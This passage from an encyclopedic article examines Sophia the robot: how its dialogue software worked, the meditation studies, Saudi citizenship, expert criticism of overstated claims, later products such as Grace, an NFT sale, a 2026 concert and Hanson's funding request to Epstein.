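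| OpenCog | A program selected replies using goals, rules and some reasoning | Research and a few demonstrations |

Most public appearances used the timeline editor or the chatbot. Goertzel wrote that he and Hanson tended to prefer the modes in which they could not predict what the robot would say.

In chatbot mode, the robot worked much like the 2005 Philip K. Dick android, but it drew mainly on replies written for Sophia rather than on Dick's interviews. Goertzel told Quartz in 2017 that the closest comparison was Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He said Sophia combined phrases to suit the context but "doesn't understand everything she's saying."

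The robot's surroundings caused much of the difficulty. Glare interfered with the cameras, and the speech recognisers of the time could not handle Hong Kong accents, so the dialogue program often received the wrong words. Goertzel's team built what software engineers call a walking skeleton, a working system made of simple versions of every part, which they could then improve one at a time.

OpenCog played a small part in Sophia until late in this period. At an AGI conference in 2016, OpenCog ran a conversation in which Sophia's lines came largely from statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels. But Goertzel wrote in 2018 that it had become stable enough to control the robot live only in "the last few months". So when Sophia became famous in 2016 and 2017, the robot's AGI software was still mostly a research project.

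People wrote Sophia's speeches and most of the chatbot's replies, and staff sometimes monitored conversations and intervened. Goertzel's three systems do not include an operator typing Sophia's replies during a show. His team did this once with the rebuilt Dick android, in Austin, and did not tell the visitors until afterwards.

### The meditation experiments

The best-documented conversations with Sophia took place in September 2017, when Hanson and Goertzel tested it as a meditation guide. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports on ten people who each spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot in Hong Kong. Participants filled in questionnaires about mood and love before and after, and wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeats. On average, they reported more loving feelings and a better mood, and their heart rates fell.

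The researchers called the pilot "an exciting success" but also "preliminary and inconclusive", because it was small and had no matched controls. Sitting quietly through a guided meditation could slow the heart and lift the mood whether a person or a robot gave the instructions.

In one session, Sophia stopped speaking for about eight minutes. Staff outside noticed from the transcript and eventually prompted the robot to continue. The participant, who had been sitting with his eyes closed, later described a transcendent experience. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the malfunction had helped, which is a reason to doubt that the software was responsible for the experience.

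*Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*, a 2018 workshop paper by Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, including Hanson, gives fuller results. The first experiment had 26 participants, probably including the original ten, and again found that loving feelings increased and mood improved. In the second, 35 people spoke with Sophia, with an on-screen version of it, or with a voice alone. Loving feelings rose again across the whole group, but the improvement in mood was no longer statistically significant.

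Mossbridge and colleagues argue that the technology caused the effect, because people who only heard the voice changed little. This evidence is weak because each group had about a dozen people. The researchers tested for changes within each group but did not report a direct comparison between the groups. Nobody did the exercises with a human guide, so the study cannot show that a robot adds anything to the meditation.

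The team's 2017 research report also credits OpenCog, alongside a chatbot tool called ChatScript, with supplying the robot's "underlying intelligence". This first description made the software sound more advanced than it was. Goertzel later wrote in a post that the pilot used "a relatively simple chat-bot type control script", and the workshop paper likewise describes a dialogue engine based on ChatScript. OpenCog took over only in the second experiment, in 2018.

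### A citizen without papers

On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen. *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (Korosec, 2017) reported that this was the first time a country had given a robot citizenship. Hanson later said the announcement had surprised him.

The grant of citizenship had no apparent legal effect. In November, Hanson Robotics told Quartz that it was still waiting for formal documents and for a discussion of what citizenship meant for a robot. It was also unclear which machine was the citizen, since the company was building several copies. A spokesperson said that Sophia was the "holistic entity and concept" and that an identical robot would not have a separate identity. Citizenship laws deal with individual people, and a concept cannot hold a passport, vote or stand trial. Without a decree that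 settled such questions, the grant was honorary in practice.

The British Council described the announcement as careful marketing, meant to present Saudi Arabia as a leader in technology. Fernandes, in a master's thesis on the case, concluded that the government had not planned the citizenship process well, and contrasted the robot's freedoms with those of Saudi women. Both judgements can be right, because the government could have planned the publicity well while giving little thought to the law.

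In November 2017 the UN Development Programme named Sophia its first Innovation Champion for Asia and the Pacific. This was a publicity role with no legal standing, but it was the robot's second official endorsement within a month.

### The critics and the replies

In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Sophia "Potemkin AI" on Twitter, a reference to the sham villages said to have impressed a Russian empress. He also criticised journalists for covering the robot. That November Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, acknowledged in Forbes that show robots have a long history, but argued that Sophia was misleading the public and policymakers about the state of AI.

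Goertzel replied that he had never said Sophia was close to human intelligence. He also objected that LeCun worked for Facebook, which he accused of using machine learning to push people towards consumerism and political extremism. True or not, that accusation is irrelevant to whether Sophia's shows misled anyone.

Goertzel's better argument is that he had explained the software in public. His article for the online magazine H+ did set out the three control systems, but he wrote it just after the Saudi announcement, more than a year and a half after the robot's debut. Far more people had watched Sophia on television than would read H+. Goertzel also says he had to nudge Hanson Robotics to be more open, so the company had presumably been less open before.

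According to Goertzel, Hanson did not object to telling audiences how the robot worked but doubted that it would matter: "You can tell people exactly how it's working and they won't care." Goertzel agreed, citing some visitors in Austin who met the man who had been typing the Dick android's words and still felt that they had spoken to Dick. People clearly do attribute minds to things with faces, but a few visitors who learned the truth afterwards are weak evidence on whether an honest introduction helps. If audiences are that easy to persuade, the people on stage with the robot have more reason to be careful about what they claim.

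Hanson described Sophia carelessly. On *The Tonight Show* in April 2017, the host Jimmy Fallon asked whether Sophia was "basically alive", and Hanson falsely answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Later that year, Goertzel told a reporter that a beautiful, smiling robot face gives people the feeling that AGI "may indeed be nearby and viable". He regarded that feeling as a benefit of the shows, so it is difficult to blame the audience alone for the misunderstanding.

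On this point the technical record supports LeCun and Sharkey. At the United Nations and on television, Sophia spoke lines that people had written, and it rarely used the software most relevant to AGI. LeCun went too far if he meant that the robot had no working technology behind its face. It tracked faces, recognised speech and selected replies, and Hanson said the company released about 70 percent of its code. Experts who reviewed the open code for Quartz concluded that Sophia was "a chatbot with a face". Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, told the magazine that others had done each part better, and that Sophia's main contribution was probably to make many humanlike parts work together.

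Goertzel defends the illusion by arguing that a sick patient may respond better to a warm face than to a metallic one, even after hearing that the robot does not fully understand. That may be true of a nursing robot whose patients know what it is, but it does not justify telling a television audience that a chatbot is alive. By September 2018 Hanson was describing Sophia to Jewell more modestly, as a robot with "rudimentary understanding".

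## Later products, funding questions and present role, 2019 to 2026

By 2019 Sophia was famous, but Hanson Robotics did not sell it. Jeanne Lim, a marketing specialist who had worked at Apple, Cisco and Dell, became chief executive that January. She told Segarra (2019), in *Hanson Robotics Names Jeanne Lim As CEO*, that Sophia was like a concept car, which a manufacturer shows to attract attention while it sells plainer models.

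Lim named two plainer products. Sage, a customisable robot that ran on Sophia's software, would check in airport passengers and their bags. Little Sophia, a toy just over a foot tall, was meant to interest girls in science and engineering. Lim expected it by the last quarter of 2019, at a price of $159, or $99 for Kickstarter backers. Hanson Robotics also promised delivery at the end of that year, in a press kit that described the toy as a prototype. There is no good evidence that Little Sophia was delivered on time or that any airport used Sage.

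Demand was part of the problem. Lim said that banks, insurers, airports and health-care companies were approaching the firm, but that some wanted robots without knowing what to do with them.

### Thousands of robots

By January 2021 Hanson was chief executive again and was citing the pandemic as a reason to buy robots. *Makers of Sophia the robot plan mass rollout amid pandemic* (Hennessy, 2021) reports his argument that the world would need more automation to keep people safe, and that humanlike robots could help those who were lonely and isolated. The company said four models, including Sophia, would start leaving factories in the first half of the year. Two years earlier, Lim had ruled out selling Sophia.

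Hanson aimed to sell "thousands" of large and small robots in 2021 but gave no exact figure. Including small robots made the target much easier to reach, since the company had already reported selling thousands of its small Professor Einstein robots a year.

In June 2021 Hanson said that each full-size android cost about as much to make as a luxury car costs to buy, and that the cost would fall once the company was making tens or hundreds of thousands. But few hospitals or shops would order on that scale until the price had fallen. Johan Hoorn, a professor of social robotics at Hong Kong Polytechnic University who had done research with Sophia, told Hennessy that the technology was still at a relatively early stage, though the pandemic might bring it to market sooner.

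No known sales figures show that Hanson Robotics sold thousands of robots that year. Its newest android was still a prototype at the end of June 2021.

### Grace, the robot nurse

That prototype was Grace, a robot for hospitals and for elderly people isolated by the pandemic. It came from Awakening Health, a joint venture between Hanson Robotics and the AI developer Singularity Studio. According to *Awakening Health Launches Humanoid Robot Healthcare Assistant Named Grace*, the hardware was a newer version of Sophia and the AI came from SingularityNET, the marketplace that Hanson and Goertzel helped found.

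In a June 2021 report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai, Reuters described Grace, a robot in a blue nurse's uniform that spoke English, Mandarin and Cantonese. Hanson said it could simulate the action of more than 48 major facial muscles, and that he had made it look slightly like an anime character. A thermal camera in its chest took patients' temperatures. Reuters also reported that Grace used AI to diagnose patients. A thermal camera can detect a fever but cannot identify the cause, and no known trial tested Grace's diagnoses.

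David Lake, who ran the joint venture, planned to mass-produce a test version of Grace by August 2021 and fully deploy the robot in 2022, in places including Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Korea. AMMG (2022), which organises meetings on age-management medicine, advertised a personal appearance by Grace at a conference in Denver in October 2022, along with a talk by Goertzel.

A Canadian trial offered the best chance of finding out whether Grace helped anyone. *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness in long-term care* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to recruit 74 lonely residents of three care homes in Montreal and Ottawa and assign half of them at random to Grace. Those residents would spend 30 minutes with the robot twice a week for eight weeks, talking about their interests, listening to music, singing or meditating. The others would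 continue the homes' usual activities. Researchers who did not know which group a resident was in would measure loneliness on a standard 20-question scale, along with stress and depression.

This was a more serious test than the company's robots had usually faced, with a comparison group several times larger than those in the Sophia meditation study. But the Grace group would get an extra hour of attention each week, so a good result could not have shown whether the robot or the attention had helped. Co-author Edward Monroe worked for Awakening Health and is probably the Eddie Monroe who led the technical work on the meditation study.

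The Lady Davis Institute, a Montreal research centre, had planned to start the trial on 1 September 2022, but it never began. When the protocol appeared that October, the team had neither recruited anyone nor asked for ethics approval. The registry entry, Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*, lists the trial as withdrawn, with no participants.

Grace did reach at least one home, the Résidence Pearl & Theo in Montreal. McGill University's *AI Digital Nurse Assistant (ADiNA)* mentions the deployment, which was part of a study on loneliness, but no results from it are known. The McGill researchers thought such robots too expensive for many homes and began developing a computer-generated on-screen character instead. As with Zeno, no known results show that the robot is worth its extra cost over a screen.

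### A self-portrait, a film and a concert

Unlike the androids, Sophia's art found a buyer quickly. In March 2021 the digital work *Sophia Instantiation* sold for $688,888 as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique code on a blockchain that records who owns a digital item. According to Artdaily's *The latest artist selling NFTs?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, the buyer received a 12-second video and a physical picture, which Sophia had painted on a printout of its self-portrait. The video shows a portrait of Sophia by the Italian artist Andrea Bonaceto turning into the robot's digital version of it.

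The wider collection took more than $1 million, according to Hypebeast's *Sophia the Robot's Hand-Painted NFT Self-Portrait Fetches Over $700,000 USD*. Hanson Robotics would have had to sell about 4,300 Little Sophias at full price to match what the single video brought in, but it is unclear how Bonaceto, the company and the auction site divided the money. The sale was also unusually well timed. That same month Christie's sold a digital work by the artist Beeple for nearly $70 million, and sceptics were already calling the market a bubble.

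The sale is a poor measure of Sophia's ability as an artist. Bonaceto made the original portrait, software transformed it, and the robot painted on a print of the result. Collectors were also paying for Sophia's fame and for a work that SingularityNET advertised as the first NFT generated by a humanoid robot's AI.

Two American film-makers, Jon Kasbe and Crystal Moselle, followed Hanson at work on Sophia for the documentary *My Robot Sophia*. It premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2022. The broadcaster Showtime planned to release it that September, but it came out only in May 2025, through the distributor Gravitas Ventures.

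On 29 April 2026, Sophia sang three original songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at the East Kowloon Cultural Centre. The university ran the project. Its *HKBU Symphony Orchestra utilises AI and art tech to redefine live music* (2026) names Johnny Poon, the dean of creative arts, as artistic director and curator, and says that Lam Kwan-fai and his team composed the songs' orchestral parts. Poon, who also conducted, told Ho (2026), for a June article in the South China Morning Post, that he had seen Sophia sing in one of the newspaper's videos and wondered how the robot would sound with a live orchestra.

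Between songs, Sophia told the audience that it had written the lyrics with a music coach, Jovanka von Wilsdorf, and other musicians, and that one song was for "a close friend of ours" who had been feeling low. It is unclear how much of the writing the software did. The company's staff list includes two senior content developers and a senior personality developer, so people probably still write much of the character.

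### The request to Jeffrey Epstein

In 2019 Business Insider reported that the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender who died that year, had claimed that he funded Sophia. Hanson denied that Epstein had directly funded the robot or the company. Files released by the US Justice Department and reported on by The Verge in February 2026 show that Hanson had asked Epstein for money.

The requests date from January 2013, three years before Hanson Robotics first activated Sophia. In *Next Meeting, and materials* (Groff and Hanson, 2013), Hanson explains that an email to Epstein has bounced and asks an assistant, Lesley Groff, to pass on the attached white paper and CV. This is probably the CV that supplies much of what is known about his early jobs. Six days later he emailed *Brief proposal for the Genius Machines project* (Hanson, 2013).

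Hanson asked for $3 million over three years to build "robots with genius-level intellect and sexy android bodies". He wanted $1.5 million at the start and $750,000 in each of the next two years. One copy of the proposal, epstein-data's *GENI-Lab Proposal*, mistakenly gives the yearly sum as "$750". Another version, Epstein Files' *GENI-Lab, a Project to Realize Genius Machines* (2026), has "$750k", the only one of the two figures that adds up to $3 million.

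The timetable was extremely optimistic. Hanson promised a walking, talking female android within nine months and a presentation by the robot at TED within twelve. He promised "human-level general intelligence" in the third year, although the proposal's own milestones describe a robot generally as smart as a small child by then. Nobody had built such a machine by 2016. As far as the documents show, Hanson developed Sophia without this plan's budget. Sophia first walked in public in 2018.

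None of these documents records a payment to Hanson or his company. A publicity text among the files, epstein-data's *Science Philanthropist, Jeffrey Epstein, Backs the First Free Thinking Robots*, credits Epstein with funding AI scientists "from Hong Kong and Texas" and praises Hanson Robotics. This promotional claim does not establish that the company received money. The documents show a request and are consistent with Hanson's denial.

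Goertzel received money from Epstein for his own research. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, Mycroft traced at least $113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015. Some of that money helped to secure Hong Kong government grants. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

Goertzel's own total is higher because it covers more projects and more years. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he puts it at about $360,000 since 2001, says he regrets taking the money, and lists the donations by year. The list does not include Hanson or Hanson Robotics as a recipient. He writes that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing, but the donations he lists from 2009 onwards add up to about $260,000.

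### Hanson's position in 2026

Hanson is most likely still chief executive. Hanson Robotics' undated *Meet the Team* page lists him as "CEO, Founder", and he is the only person on the company's *Leadership* page, also undated. The latest dated report to give him the title is the New York Times article on the art sale, from March 2021. Jong Lee held the post in 2014, and Lim held it from January 2019 until at least that April.

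The company's scientific leadership is less clear. In April 2019 Hanson Robotics appointed Amit Kumar Pandey, previously chief scientist at SoftBank Robotics Europe, as chief technology officer and chief science officer (Hanson Robotics, 2019). Neither Pandey nor Goertzel is on the team page, which lists no chief scientist. The most senior technical staff listed are a lead software engineer and a manager of language software.

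The page lists just over 20 people, compared with a staff of about 50 in early 2018. The list may be incomplete, so it is weak evidence that the company has shrunk. Several of the people listed work in manufacturing or production, which fits the plan to make robots in volume but does not show how many the company made.

The latest dated record of Awakening Health, another of Hanson's ventures, is from autumn 2022. It is unclear whether he still has a role at SingularityNET, also one of his ventures. Hanson Robotics was still operating from Hong Kong in spring 2026, when it supplied Sophia for the concert.
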